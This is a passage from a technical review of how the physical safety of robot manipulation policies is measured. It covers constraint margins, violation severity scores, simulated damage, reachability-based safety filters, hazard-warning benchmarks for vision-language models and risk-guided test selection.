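Suppose the robot exerts 10, 120, 170 and 40 N at four successive moments. The margins below the 200 N limit are 190, 80, 30 and 160 N, so ρ, the smallest margin, is 30 N. If the third force had been 230 N, ρ would be −30 N, however small the other forces were.

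The remaining rules combine statements. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two margins, and "or" takes the larger. "If A, then B" means the same as "not A, or B", so its margin is the larger of −ρ(A) and ρ(B). This rule suits constraints that apply only some of the time, such as "if the robot is carrying the cup, the tilt is below 15°". Carrying can be represented by a signal that is 1 while the robot carries the cup and 0 otherwise. With a threshold of 0.5, "the robot is carrying the cup" has a margin of 0.5 when true and −0.5 when false. While the cup stands on the table, the whole statement has a margin of at least 0.5, whatever the tilt. While the robot carries the cup at a tilt of 10°, the margin is the larger of −0.5 and 5, which is 5.

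The rule for "and" works poorly when the margins have different units. Combining a force margin of 30 N with a displacement margin of 0.002 m gives 0.002, only because meters are large units. The combined margin's sign still shows whether the robot broke any constraint, but its size means little.

### Eight families of constraints

Fan and colleagues apply these rules to two existing simulation benchmarks for VLAs, LIBERO (tabletop tasks) and RoboCasa-365 (kitchen tasks), which normally record only whether the robot completed the task. They leave the tasks and policies unchanged and score the recorded rollouts using eight families of constraints. In the table below, a bystander object is any object that the robot has no reason to move. The last column gives the anchor, the value at which a violation counts as fully severe.

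| Constraint family | Limit | Source of the limit | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force between arm and furniture | 200 N | ISO/TS 15066 | 400 N |
| Force between held object and furniture | 200 N | ISO/TS 15066 | 400 N |
| Highest force in any contact | 200 N | ISO/TS 15066 | 400 N |
| Displacement of a bystander object | 5 mm | Boundary between touching and pushing, with an earlier benchmark as reference | 10 mm |
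| Tilt of an object during transport | 15° | Cautious stand-in for spilling or tipping | 30° |
| Downward slip in the gripper | 2 cm | Sign of a failing grasp before an obvious drop | 5 cm |
| Highest joint torque | 87 N·m | Data sheet of the Franka Panda arm | 174 N·m |
| Contact of the arm with itself | None allowed | Geometry of the robot | Any contact |

Fan and colleagues required every limit to be set independently of the results of the policies under test, but some of their sources fit better than others. The torque limit is a real hardware limit for four of the arm's joints, but it is lenient for the wrist joints, which are rated at 12 N·m. The force limits come from a specification for contact between robots and people, but the simulated scenes contain no people. A shelf can withstand forces that would shatter a wine glass, yet the main scores use 200 N for both. Without people in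 the scenes, a robot could also satisfy all eight constraints while swinging its arm through the place where a cook would stand, so this benchmark cannot replace the separation measures used in factories.

Not every constraint makes sense for every task. Inserting a bottle into a wine rack requires a tilt of about 60°, and opening a drawer requires the arm to pull on furniture. Each task therefore has tags that describe what it involves, what the objects are like and which quantities the simulator records. A constraint applies only if the task has all the tags it requires and none of the tags that rule it out. For example, the tilt limit does not apply to an empty bowl because the bowl has the tag "non-spillable". Between three and seven constraints apply to each of the 58 tasks.

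A tag switches a constraint off for the whole rollout, which can hide violations. In one task, the robot puts a mug in a microwave and closes the door. Because the door has to move, the limit on displacing other objects does not apply, so a robot that shoved a plate aside on the way to the microwave would not be penalized. Fan and colleagues accept such omissions to avoid penalizing necessary motion.

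### Scoring the depth of a violation

To compare violations in newtons, millimeters and degrees, Fan and colleagues put them on a common scale, the Violation Severity Index. For a constraint with limit τ, anchor s and margin ρ, the depth of the violation is

d = min(1, max(0, −ρ) / |s − τ|).

With a limit of 200 N and an anchor of 400 N, a contact of 201 N has a margin of −1 N and a depth of 1/200, or 0.005. A contact of 500 N has a margin of −300 N, which gives 300/200, or 1.5, and the formula caps this at 1. A count of violations would treat the two contacts alike. A rollout's score is the depth of its worst violation, and a policy's index is the average score over all its rollouts, with safe ones counting as 0.

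A score of 1 represents different amounts of harm in different families. Most anchors are simply twice the limit. Fan and colleagues took the factor of two for force from the ISO specification, which allows twice as much force in brief contact with a person as in sustained contact.

The published formulas also appear to make the index almost insensitive to tilt. If the robot carries a cup at 40°, the rule for "if" returns the larger of −0.5 and −25, so the margin is −0.5 and the depth is only 0.5/15, or 0.03. A cup held upside down would score the same. The published results fit this inference. When Fan and colleagues raised the tilt limit from 15° to 30°, the share of safe kitchen rollouts rose from 49.1% to 53.0%, but the average index fell only from 0.251 to 0.250. The newly safe rollouts had broken no other constraint, so the index would have fallen by about 0.02 if their average depth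 had been one half.

### Unsafe successes

Fan and colleagues evaluated 18 policies on the tabletop tasks, with 800 rollouts per policy, and nine on the kitchen tasks, with 900 per policy. Fifteen of the tabletop policies completed more than 90% of their tasks, but 18 to 28% of their rollouts broke at least one constraint. On the kitchen tasks, 38 to 56% of the successful rollouts broke at least one.

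Policies that succeeded more often were not reliably safer. Among five kitchen policies that started from the same states, the success rate ranged from 43.1% to 81.9%, while the share of safe rollouts stayed between 48.9% and 52.0%. The policy with the highest success rate came sixth of nine in safety. Policies also ranked differently by the frequency of unsafe successes than by the severity of violations. A VLA called π₀ had the fewest unsafe successes in the kitchen, at 12.3% of its rollouts, but the worst severity index, at 0.318. Its successor, π₀.₅, had more unsafe successes, at 19.8%, but a better severity index, at 0.195. Part of the difference in severity may come from the weak scoring of tilt, since π₀.₅ broke the tilt limit in 19.4% of its rollouts and π₀ in 8.0%.

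Some of the violations may be due to the task or the limit rather than the policy. In one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful rollout of every policy broke a constraint. In three other tasks, even the policy with the lowest violation rate broke one in more than half of its successes. Fan and colleagues leave open whether the policies share a flaw or the limits rule out contact that the task requires. The second case would repeat, with a 200 N limit, the mistake that Rasouli and colleagues found in the collision rate.

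### Damage, order and inaction

A force limit is only a stand-in for damage. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, simulate the damage itself by giving the robot and each object a health score that starts at 100 and falls to 0. For mechanical damage, their software splits each contact force into a part along the object's acceleration, which dominates in an impact, and a part at right angles to it, which captures squeezing or pushing against something that cannot move. If F₁ and F₂ are the totals of these parts over all contacts, the load L and the health lost in one time step are

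L = αF₁ + βF₂,
loss = λ · max(L − L₀, 0).

The weights α and β, the tolerated load L₀ and the rate λ depend on the material. Suppose a glass has α = β = 1, a tolerated load of 40 N and a rate of 0.5 points per newton. A load of 60 N then does 10 points of damage per time step and destroys the glass in ten steps, while a load of 39 N does no harm however long it lasts. Above the tolerated load, damage therefore depends on duration, whereas the Violation Severity Index uses only the worst moment.

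Heat and liquid damage work the same way. An object loses health while its temperature is outside a tolerated range, or while too many simulated liquid particles touch it. This covers hazards that the eight families miss, such as water on a laptop, but only one of the two simulators that Balaji and colleagues use can model heat and liquids. In their tests, GR00T, a VLA from NVIDIA that they did not train further, opened a microwave door in 92% of rollouts but opened it without damage in only 4%.

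Neither force nor health shows whether a robot has done things in the wrong order, such as lifting a jar before closing it. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) expresses such requirements in a temporal logic whose statements are either true or false. For example, one rule is that the jar stays on the table until it is closed. Software turns each rule into a small state machine that follows the simulation and enters a permanent "violated" state as soon as the robot breaks the rule. Signal temporal logic can also express "until", but all eight families in SafeVLA-Bench use only "always". *ManiGuard*'s benchmark has 200 household tasks. Even after the policies had trained on safe demonstrations of those tasks, 6 to 21% of their successful rollouts broke a rule.

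A robot that never touches the jar obeys the rule perfectly. Before that training, the policies kept to the rules in 78 to 83% of rollouts while completing fewer than 2% of the tasks. Between half and four-fifths of this apparent safety came from rollouts in which the robot never touched a relevant object. Peng and colleagues therefore also report the violation rate among engaged rollouts, those in which the robot touched at least one such object. The overall rate is a product:

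violation rate = share of engaged rollouts × violation rate among engaged rollouts.

For π₀.₅, training raised the first factor from 41% to 84% and lowered the second from 54% to 21%, so the overall violation rate fell from about 22% to 17.5%. For π₀, training also lowered the second factor, but the robot engaged so much more often that the overall rate rose from 16.7% to 23.8%. A tester who looked only at the overall rate would conclude that training made π₀ less safe. Road safety statistics avoid a similar error by dividing crashes by miles driven, although Peng and colleagues do not make that comparison.

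The scores that Rasouli and colleagues propose are open to this problem. Both build on the household benchmark BEHAVIOR-1K, which gives partial credit for the share of sub-goals met at the end of a rollout. The first score cancels the credit for a sub-goal if the robot leaves an object such as a kettle tilted by more than 30°, or drops or mishandles something fragile. In one example, a robot meets three of four sub-goals but drops a mixer, and its score falls from 0.75 to 0.50. The second score adds a sub-goal for each supporting object, such as a chopping board. The robot meets this sub-goal unless the object falls, moves more than 10 cm or otherwise becomes a hazard, so a robot that stands still meets all of the added sub-goals. In the cabbage-cooking task, one policy met none of the original sub-goals in any trial and still averaged 0.389.

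### Simulated and real violations

All these measures are easiest to compute in simulation, where the software computes every force and position. Evidence on how well the results carry over to real robots is mixed and comes from three small experiments.

Balaji and colleagues trained two policies in simulation for each of two tasks, putting a cereal box on a shelf next to fragile objects and pouring water near a laptop. One policy learned from demonstrations that people recorded without seeing the health scores. The other learned from a larger collection, filtered to remove every demonstration in which an object's health fell below 95. On a real Franka arm, with 20 trials for each method, unsafe behavior fell from 75% with the first method to 15% with the second, and safe completion rose from 5% to 65%. This is good evidence that the simulated damage signal can help produce safer robots,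 but weaker evidence that the health scores are accurate, because the researchers judged safety on the real arm by whether they saw spills, toppled objects or other unsafe contact. The larger collection also included demonstrations by people who had watched the health scores as they worked, so filtering may not explain the whole improvement.

Peng and colleagues ran three policies in matched scenes in simulation and on a real arm, with 30 rollouts in each setting for each of twelve combinations of policy and condition. The correlation between simulated and real rates was 0.91 for success and 0.88 for safe success, but only 0.09 for violations. The same kinds of unsafe behavior appeared in both settings, such as knocking an object over before opening a drawer, but their frequency in simulation did not predict their frequency on the real robot. The scenes matched only approximately, and a human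 operator, rather than software, judged the real rollouts. Even so, the result is a serious problem for estimating real risk from simulated violations.

In the third experiment, Fan and colleagues ran a VLA on a low-cost arm that put packages in a box. Four of the 26 successful rollouts broke a constraint because the package slipped or fell too early, though it still ended up in the box. Their simulations had recorded no violations of the slip constraint. The simulated grip may be more secure than a real one, although the comparison is loose because the arms, tasks and methods of judging differed. Simulated forces are also uncertain. Fan and colleagues note that the simulator computes contact once per time step, which smooths brief impacts and makes their measured size depend partly on the software.

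### Borrowed and hand-set limits

The most obvious objection to these measures is that someone has to choose the limits. An object that should stay put can move 5 mm in SafeVLA-Bench, but 10 cm, twenty times as far, in the score from Rasouli and colleagues. Peng and colleagues count an object as upright when it is tilted by up to 15° if it holds liquid, but up to 45° in some other tasks. Balaji and colleagues need people to enter tolerances for each object by hand, but expect that language models could supply many of them.

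Fan and colleagues tried to add a ninth constraint, on the twisting load that a contact puts on the robot. Computing it and the existing constraints for 600 stored rollouts took 1.3 seconds. But the only limit available was 87 N·m for a joint, which does not apply to an external load, so they left the new constraint out of the scores.

Fan and colleagues also rescored the same rollouts with different limits to test how much the limits matter. The absolute rates changed a great deal. With a force limit of 100 N, 71% of successful kitchen rollouts were unsafe, compared with 46% at 200 N and 26% at 500 N. The researchers report that the ranking of the policies was more stable. Over six moderate changes to the limits, the average Kendall's τ was 0.84, where 1 means two rankings are identical and −1 means one reverses the other.

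That average is somewhat inflated, because in 33 of the 90 comparisons the new limit did not change any policy's value. In the other 57, the average was 0.75 and the best policy stayed the same in 39. Changing the force limit had the largest effect. Halving it lowered τ to 0.55 for the share of safe rollouts, and raising it to 500 N changed which policy was safest in all five groups of tasks, although this count treats a new tie as a change. The finding that some successful rollouts are unsafe was more robust. When Fan and colleagues ignored force violations lasting only one time step, 10 to 22% of rollouts by the best tabletop policies were still unsafe, as were 26 to 46% of successful kitchen rollouts. Limits of this quality can support a rough comparison between policies, but they cannot establish what share of rollouts would do harm in a real kitchen.

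### The margin before a violation

The Violation Severity Index is 0 for every rollout that stays within the limits. With a limit of 200 N, a robot that pressed on a shelf with 20 N and one that pressed with 199 N get the same score, although their margins are 180 N and 1 N. The positive margin may be more useful for choosing tests, since it could identify near misses and guide a search before any violation has occurred.

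*ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the margin in roughly this way. The benchmark has 66 simulated scenarios and tracks signed margins for force, clearance, distance from hot regions and the gap between two robot arms, along with a similar score for the order of actions. Each has a warning band between zero and a small positive value ε. For example, if a robot must stay 2 cm from a glass and ε is 3 cm, a clearance of 4 cm leaves a margin of 2 cm, which is within the band. Each time step in the band adds a penalty that grows as the margin shrinks, and a second measure counts the steps spent in the band or below it. Two rollouts that both succeed without a violation can therefore score differently if one skirts the glass for several seconds and the other takes a wider path. Someone has to choose the width of the band, just as someone has to choose the threshold on time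 to collision that defines a near miss in driving.

The margin from a single run can mislead, because many learned policies choose their motions partly at random. Fan and colleagues ran π₀.₅ eight times from each of 20 starting states in a task that involved lifting a bowl off a small dish. In 19 of the 20 states, some of the successful runs were safe and others were not. If a tester had run each concrete scenario only once, the classification of many of them would have depended on chance.

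Margins also differ in how much warning they give. Once a robot has tilted a carried object too far or pushed another one aside, the violation typically lasts a second or more. Force violations are much shorter, with a median of 0.05 s in the tabletop tasks and 0.2 s in the kitchen, and Fan and colleagues found little gradual decline in the force margin beforehand. The lowest force margin can still rank rollouts after they end, but it gives almost no notice of an impact. To anticipate one, a tester would have to look at the motion before contact, such as the gripper's speed as it approaches the shelf.

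## The case for measuring whether harm can still be avoided

A tester can get earlier warning of harm than a force margin gives by checking which actions the robot can still take. By this measure, a moment is critical when few of the available actions would avoid a collision, spill, breakage or other harm. A robot that carries a full cup slowly past a vase has many safe ways to continue. If it swings the cup quickly towards the vase, it may have to hit the vase or spill the drink, even though it has not yet broken any constraint.

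### The best outcome still available

Reachability analysis, a branch of control theory, makes this idea precise. It starts from a margin ℓ(x), which is negative if the state x counts as harm and positive otherwise. Signal temporal logic scores a finished rollout by its lowest margin. The reachability value scores a state instead, by the lowest margin in the best rollout that could follow from it:

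V(x) = max over π of [ min over s ≥ 0 of ℓ(x_s) ],

where π is a policy and x_s is the state it leads to after s seconds. As Cao and Bansal explain in *When World Models Lie* (2026), a negative value means that the system will fail despite its best efforts. A glass that has just slipped out of the gripper may be in such a state, since it is still intact but the robot can no longer catch it.

The value also satisfies a recursive equation. If f(x, a) is the state that follows when the robot takes action a in state x, then

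V(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max over a of V(f(x, a)) }.

The value now is therefore the current margin or the value after the best next action, whichever is lower. V measures how much margin the best action secures, not how many actions are safe. A tester can count the safe actions by computing V(f(x, a)) for each action and counting the positive results.

The driving metrics can be read as simplified versions of this value, although that comparison is an inference. Time to collision assumes constant velocity instead of the best response, so it measures how soon harm would occur if nobody responded. Required deceleration includes a response and measures how hard the vehicle or robot would have to brake, but not whether it can brake that hard.

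Suppose a robot moves a tray straight towards an obstacle 0.10 m away and can respond only by braking. At speed v and constant deceleration a, it stops in a distance of v²/(2a).

| Speed | Available braking | Time to collision | Required deceleration | Stopping distance | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 2 m/s² | 0.2 s | 1.25 m/s² | 0.0625 m | 0.0375 m |
| 0.8 m/s | 2 m/s² | 0.125 s | 3.2 m/s² | 0.16 m | −0.06 m |
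| 0.5 m/s | 1 m/s², to avoid a spill | 0.2 s | 1.25 m/s² | 0.125 m | −0.025 m |

The first and third rows have the same time to collision and required deceleration. But if the tray holds a full bowl of soup that spills when the robot brakes harder than 1 m/s², the highest safe speed at this distance, √(2 × a × 0.10 m), falls from 0.63 to 0.45 m/s, so even 0.5 m/s is too fast. The robot can avoid the obstacle or the spill, but not both. If it could also lift the tray over the obstacle, the value might be positive in all three rows, which a measure based on braking alone would miss.

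The most useful test states are probably those where V is positive but small, because a policy can pass from there, but only if it responds well. Where V is negative, no policy could pass, so a failure shows only that the robot should not have got into that state. V also does not predict what a particular policy will do. That would require a failure score learned from the policy's own rollouts.

### Learning the value from camera images

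The tray example needs only a distance, a speed and a braking limit. Nobody has a comparably short formula for when candy will fall out of a soft bag. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) therefore learn the value from camera images. They build this "latent safety filter" in three steps.

First, they train a world model, a neural network that predicts the consequences of actions. Its encoder compresses the camera images and the arm's position readings into a set of numbers called the latent state, z. A transition model then predicts the next latent state, z′, from the current one and an action. Second, they train a failure classifier on images labeled as safe or failed. Its output is the margin ℓ(z), which training pushes above a positive number δ for safe images and below −δ for failures.

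In the third step, a reinforcement learning algorithm tries out actions inside the world model and learns the value function, so the real robot doesn't have to cause more spills. It uses a discounted form of the recursive equation, which makes the calculation converge:

V(z) = (1 − γ)ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) },

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. When the robot runs, the filter predicts the latent state that would follow from the task policy's next action. If the value of that state is above a small threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, a safety policy, trained to choose the action with the highest value, takes over.

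Nakamura and colleagues first checked the method on a simulated car that had to avoid an obstacle, where they could calculate the exact value. They tested 250 starting states from which the car could avoid the obstacle. The learned safety policy kept the car safe in 240 of these tests, compared with 246 for a policy trained on the car's true position.

In simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. The arm could touch, push and tilt the red blocks but not topple them. In one failed sequence, the value function flagged a failure at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the classifier flagged one only at step 28, when they had fallen. Over 50 starting positions, the filter reduced the share of runs with a toppled block from 36% to 20% and raised safe successes from 64% to 80%. A competing filter, which estimates the risk of a violation, reduced the share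 of runs with a toppled block to 22% only at a setting that left 70% of the runs unfinished.

In the hardware test, a robot arm picked up an open bag of Skittles. The world model learned from 1,300 recordings, of which 1,000 showed random motions, 150 showed the arm grasping the bag without a spill and 150 showed spills. Nakamura and colleagues deliberately trained one policy to lift the bag by its closed end. It spilled candy in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills were a single Skittle each. A well-trained policy spilled one Skittle in 15 runs without the filter and one in 15 runs with it.

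Fifteen runs per condition is a small sample, but the results suggest that the value can identify moments when a different action still prevents harm. Nakamura and colleagues used the value to intervene, not to choose tests. Their method needs a new value function for each new constraint. *AnySafe* (2025) instead trains one filter on many constraints, each given by an image of what to avoid, so a user can specify a new constraint at run time by supplying an image.

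### The point of no return in household videos

People can also judge by eye when harm became hard to avoid. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) contains 438 videos of robots doing dangerous things at home, such as colliding with a chair or putting a sealed container in a microwave. Some videos come from a physics simulator and others from a video generation model. In each one, annotators marked the moment the robot's action began to head towards danger, the point of no return (after which harm becomes highly probable) and the impact. The intervention deadline is 200 ms before the point of no return, to leave time to stop the robot.

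The point of no return corresponds roughly to the moment V turns negative, although "highly probable" is weaker than "unavoidable". The time remaining until then is similar to time to brake, which in driving measures how long braking can still prevent a collision. Pu and colleagues make neither comparison.

They tested whether vision-language models, which take images and text and produce text, could warn in time. A warning between the start of the dangerous action and the deadline scores 100 points. Judging by the published totals, a warning between the deadline and the point of no return scores 50, and one between that point and the impact scores 25. The table gives results for five of the 16 models and for HD-Guard, a system by Pu and colleagues in which a small model screens the video and passes doubtful cases to a larger one.

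| Model | Too early | In time | After the deadline but before impact | After impact or never | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 53.9% | 22.2% | 15.3% | 8.7% | 28.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 37.9% | 13.9% | 19.0% | 29.2% | 21.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 66.9% | 14.8% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 18.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 10.7% | 7.3% | 26.5% | 55.5% | 16.3 |
| VITA-1.5 | 76.7% | 7.5% | 1.8% | 13.9% | 8.3 |
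| HD-Guard | 24.9% | 15.1% | 27.6% | 32.2% | 24.9 |

The 16 models each warned in time in between 4% and 22% of the videos. The models that missed few dangers mostly did so by warning before the dangerous action had begun. Every video contains a hazard, so the benchmark does not measure how often a model would interrupt a robot that was doing nothing wrong. The models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better.

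The timing is less precise than the 200 ms gap between the deadline and the point of no return suggests. Before Pu and colleagues resolved disagreements, two annotators differed on the point of no return by an average of 0.80 s, four times that gap. The models also saw two seconds of video at once and named a time within it, so they could name a moment after seeing what followed it. A robot would have to wait for the answer, which took HD-Guard 3.1 s on average. The benchmark is therefore better at showing whether a model recognizes a developing hazard than whether it could stop one.

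### Assuming a fault or a few random actions

The reachability value assumes that the robot will respond as well as it can. A robot holding a full kettle over a laptop may have a high value because it can move the kettle away, but if its gripper fails, the kettle falls on the laptop.

Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *Failing Gracefully*, start from that second possibility. They assume that a failure happens now and calculate what it would hit. They divide the robot into its body, the object it carries and the contents of that object, and define the impact of a failure in state x as

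impact = sum over r and e of P(x, e, r | failure) × S(e, r),

where r is one of these parts and e is a person or object nearby. P is the probability that the failure causes r to harm e, and S is the severity of that harm. The probability of the failure itself does not enter the formula. A motion planner can add this impact, with a chosen weight, to the cost of each movement, so that the robot takes a longer route to keep hot water away from a person.

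For a dropped object, Nguyen and colleagues estimate P from how much the object and the thing below it overlap when seen from above. They divide the overlapping area by the area of each and take the larger result. If a box with a base of 100 cm² is half over a laptop of 600 cm², the two ratios are 0.5 and 0.08, so P is 0.5. Multiplying P by a severity of 10 gives an impact of 5. This is a crude estimate because it ignores the object's speed and whether it bounces or rolls.

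Nguyen and colleagues also built FailBench, a simulator that injects faults into a robot during a task. A joint can lose power or lock, a sensor can drift or drop out, and a gripper can weaken or stick. Their first test of the formula used only dropped objects. They simulated each of four routes for moving an object across a table 60 times, with a 25% chance of a drop in each run.

| Route | Predicted safety cost | Observed safety cost |
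|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.347 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 0.430 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.363 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.236 | 0.27 |

The formula correctly identified the safest and the most dangerous route. But it rated route 1 slightly safer than route 3, although the observed cost of route 1 was about eight times that of route 3. With around 15 drops per route, chance may explain part of the difference. Nguyen and colleagues attribute such mismatches to the complexity of real failures and suggest refining the probability model. The idea may still help a tester decide when to inject a fault. It also includes severity, which V covers only if someone builds it into the margin.

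Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, assume something milder than a fault. They define the criticality of a moment as the expected loss if the agent takes n random actions and then returns to its policy:

c(t, n) = E[R if the agent follows its policy] − E[R if it first takes n random actions],

where R is the total reward from time t onwards, with later rewards counting for less. If an agent collects an average of 10 points by following its policy but only 7 after four random actions, the criticality for n = 4 is 3. A computer can estimate this by saving the state of a simulation and running it many times from there, which is too slow for a warning at run time.

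Grushin and colleagues therefore look for a quick substitute for true criticality, such as the gap between the policy's scores for its best and worst actions. They use many simulated episodes to learn how large the true criticality tends to be for each value of the substitute. This gives the number of random actions that the agent can take before its expected loss exceeds a chosen tolerance, with 95% confidence. They call this number a safety margin. In Beamrider, an Atari shooting game, 47% of one agent's losses fell within the 5% of moments with the smallest margins. A person who supervised only those moments might have prevented almost half of the losses.

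Grushin and colleagues tested this on two video games. Adapting it to manipulation raises two problems. First, the reward has to include harm, because otherwise a moment is critical only if a mistake would spoil the task. Second, a few random actions can easily miss a rare disaster. If only one in a thousand possible motions would knock over a candle, a few random motions will probably all miss it, and their average loss will be small however bad the fire would be.

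### When the learned value is wrong

A serious objection to learned values is that they are least reliable in unfamiliar states, which are often the ones that most need testing. For example, Nakamura and colleagues trained a filter on a red Skittles bag, and it also prevented spills from green and purple Skittles bags, but not from bags of Classic or Peanut M&Ms. The M&M bags were stiffer, and the researchers suspect that the world model recognized them as bags of candy but could not predict how they would move.

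An unfamiliar state can even look safe. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on recordings in which a simulated car always stayed out of a forbidden area. When they tested the model on the car driving into that area, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place.

The new filter treats uncertainty as a kind of failure. Several networks predict the next latent state, and if they disagree by more than a calibrated threshold, the margin becomes negative. In a simulated task with 1,000 starting positions, an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. Failures fell from 41% without a filter to 30% with the original latent safety filter and 20% with the new one, but unfinished runs rose from 1% to 8%.

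Cao and Bansal object that the networks can agree and still be wrong. They simulated a car on a slippery patch where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks' disagreement stayed low and the car crashed. They instead compare each predicted latent state with the one inferred from the next camera image. When recent errors are large, the filter searches a wider region around its prediction and uses the lowest value there. On a real arm that tossed a tomato into a trash can, this method prevented twice as many failures as the best competing method when camera images were delayed. But it can react to an error only after the robot has begun to move, so it could not help a tester choose a scenario in advance.

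Some hazards do not show up in camera images. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had an arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. A safety filter that used only an ordinary camera failed to prevent overheating in 17 of 20 trials, while one that also used an infrared camera prevented it every time. In a second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle full of rice. The camera-only model estimated the probability of a spill at below 20% for more than half of the motions that caused one. They found that training with the extra sensor helps even if the robot later has only the ordinary camera, although it makes the robot more cautious.

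When a safety filter cannot distinguish some safe states from dangerous ones, it must reject some safe actions to block every dangerous one. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) group similar latent states and actions into cells. A filter that makes one decision per cell can reject the dangerous actions in a cell only by rejecting the safe ones too. If 200 of 1,000 recorded safe actions share a cell with a dangerous one, it must reject at least 20% of the safe actions to catch every danger in the data. In a navigation task, a separate encoder trained only on safety labels gave the smallest overlap of the three designs they compared. They also set the filter's threshold so that the probability of accepting a dangerous action stays at or below a chosen level. That guarantee holds only if new dangers resemble those used to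 set the threshold, so it does not cover unfamiliar states.

A tester can tolerate more false alarms than a working robot can. If a filter treats every unfamiliar state as dangerous, the robot may stall, but a tester who uses the same value to choose scenarios will pick states that the training data left out. The tester would still miss a dangerous state that looks familiar, such as the overheated pan.

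In simulation, a tester may not need a learned value. The tester can save a state, as Grushin and colleagues do, and run many different responses from it. If any response avoids harm, the harm was avoidable in the simulator, but if none does, the search may have missed one that would. This check also works in states outside any world model's training data, but it takes many runs for each moment and depends on how well the simulator reproduces spills and slipping objects.

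## The case for choosing scenarios by predicted failure

Trying many responses from every saved state takes a great deal of simulation and, like the measures based on distance, force and damage, requires a definition of harm. A tester who has already run a policy thousands of times can instead train a model on the record of its failures. The model predicts which untried scenarios the policy is likely to fail, and the tester can then run more of those. Nobody has to design a criticality metric by hand, because the policy's own failures show where it is weak.

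### From driving tests to robots

This approach comes directly from automated driving. In 2021, Shuo Feng and colleagues published NADE, a test environment with naturalistic and adversarial traffic that aims to estimate how often rare failures occur. A 2023 paper from the same group applied reinforcement learning to safety validation, and in 2024 Liu and Feng called the underlying problem a "curse of rarity". As a system improves, randomly chosen tests produce fewer failures, so further progress becomes harder to measure and learn from. In 2026, the group used the idea to train a vehicle as well as test one. Their method concentrates training on avoidable crashes and near misses, and hands control to a specialist driving policy when the risk is high.

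*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) extends that method to a walking robot and to robot arms. Its criticality world model is a small neural network that takes a description of a situation and outputs a score between 0 and 1 for the risk that the current policy will fail. Unlike the world models behind latent safety filters, it does not predict how the scene will change. It can score 10,000 candidate scenarios in less than a millisecond.

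The training labels come from rollouts of the policy itself, but He and colleagues assign them differently across experiments. For a four-legged robot walking over uneven ground, they label only the last four time steps of a failed rollout as failures. For a simulated arm pushed by external forces, they label every combination of state and force with the outcome of its whole rollout. In the three remaining experiments, they label each starting scene with the outcome of the rollout that began there.

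The resulting score ranks situations by risk, but it is not a calibrated probability, so a score of 0.3 does not mean that the policy fails in 30% of such situations. One reason is that failures are rare, so He and colleagues discard most of the successes before training. In the walking experiment, they keep only one in a hundred time steps from successful rollouts. If one in a hundred situations of some kind leads to failure, this leaves about one safe example for each failure, and the network learns a score near 0.5 instead of 0.01. Riskier situations should still score higher, and the next step needs only that ranking.

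### From scores to tests

To choose scenarios, a tester needs two sets of frequencies. The target distribution P(s) is how often each scenario s occurs in real use, and the proposal distribution q(s) is how often the tester selects it. He and colleagues mix risky scenarios with uniformly chosen ones:

q(s) = (1 − ε) · κ(s) / Σκ(s′) + ε / |S|,

where κ(s) is the risk score or an increasing function of it, the sum runs over all candidates, |S| is the number of candidates, and ε is the share of uniform sampling. The weight P(s)/q(s) later corrects for the altered frequencies.

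In an experiment with a real arm, there were 10,000 candidate scenarios, and ε, the share of uniform sampling, was 0.1. Uniform sampling alone would pick each candidate with a probability of 0.0001. A candidate with ten times the average score has a probability of 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.0001, or 0.00091, so it comes up about nine times as often and has a weight of 0.11. A candidate with a score of zero comes up a tenth as often as under uniform sampling and has a weight of 10. Without the uniform share, it would never come up, and if the predictor was wrong about it, the tester could not find out.

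When the tester chooses a new disturbance at every time step, the weight of a rollout is the product of the weights of its steps. Such products can become extremely large or small. In the experiment with external forces, the software therefore returns to uniform sampling once the product falls below 0.01.

### Choosing training data

He et al. use the proposal mainly to choose training data. The walking robot and the simulated arm practice under risky disturbances, while the other policies learn from expert demonstrations of risky scenes. They then redraw the training batches in proportion to P(s)/q(s), which roughly restores the original frequencies among the selected scenarios. Redrawing cannot restore scenarios that the proposal never selected, so the retrained "specialist" policy may get worse at ordinary ones. On the LIBERO tabletop tasks, the specialist failed 2.13% of the time and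 the original policy 1.87%.

For this reason, they keep both policies and add a gate that uses the specialist when the risk score exceeds a threshold and the original policy otherwise. The table compares the failure rates of the combined systems. "Random data" means the second policy learned from uniformly chosen scenarios.

| Experiment | Original policy | Random data with gate | Risk-guided data with gate | Reduction from original |
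|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go2 robot walking over bumps, simulated | 0.0358% | 0.0338% | 0.0147% | 59% |
| ManiSkill stacking and peg insertion under external forces, simulated | 5.84% | 3.27% | 2.08% | 64% |
| Putting a banana on a plate, real arm | 11.15% | 8.53% | 3.72% | 67% |
| LIBERO tabletop tasks, simulated VLA | 1.87% | 1.68% | 1.40% | 25% |
| RoboTwin two-armed tasks, simulated VLA | 14.40% | 14.00% | 13.30% | 8% |

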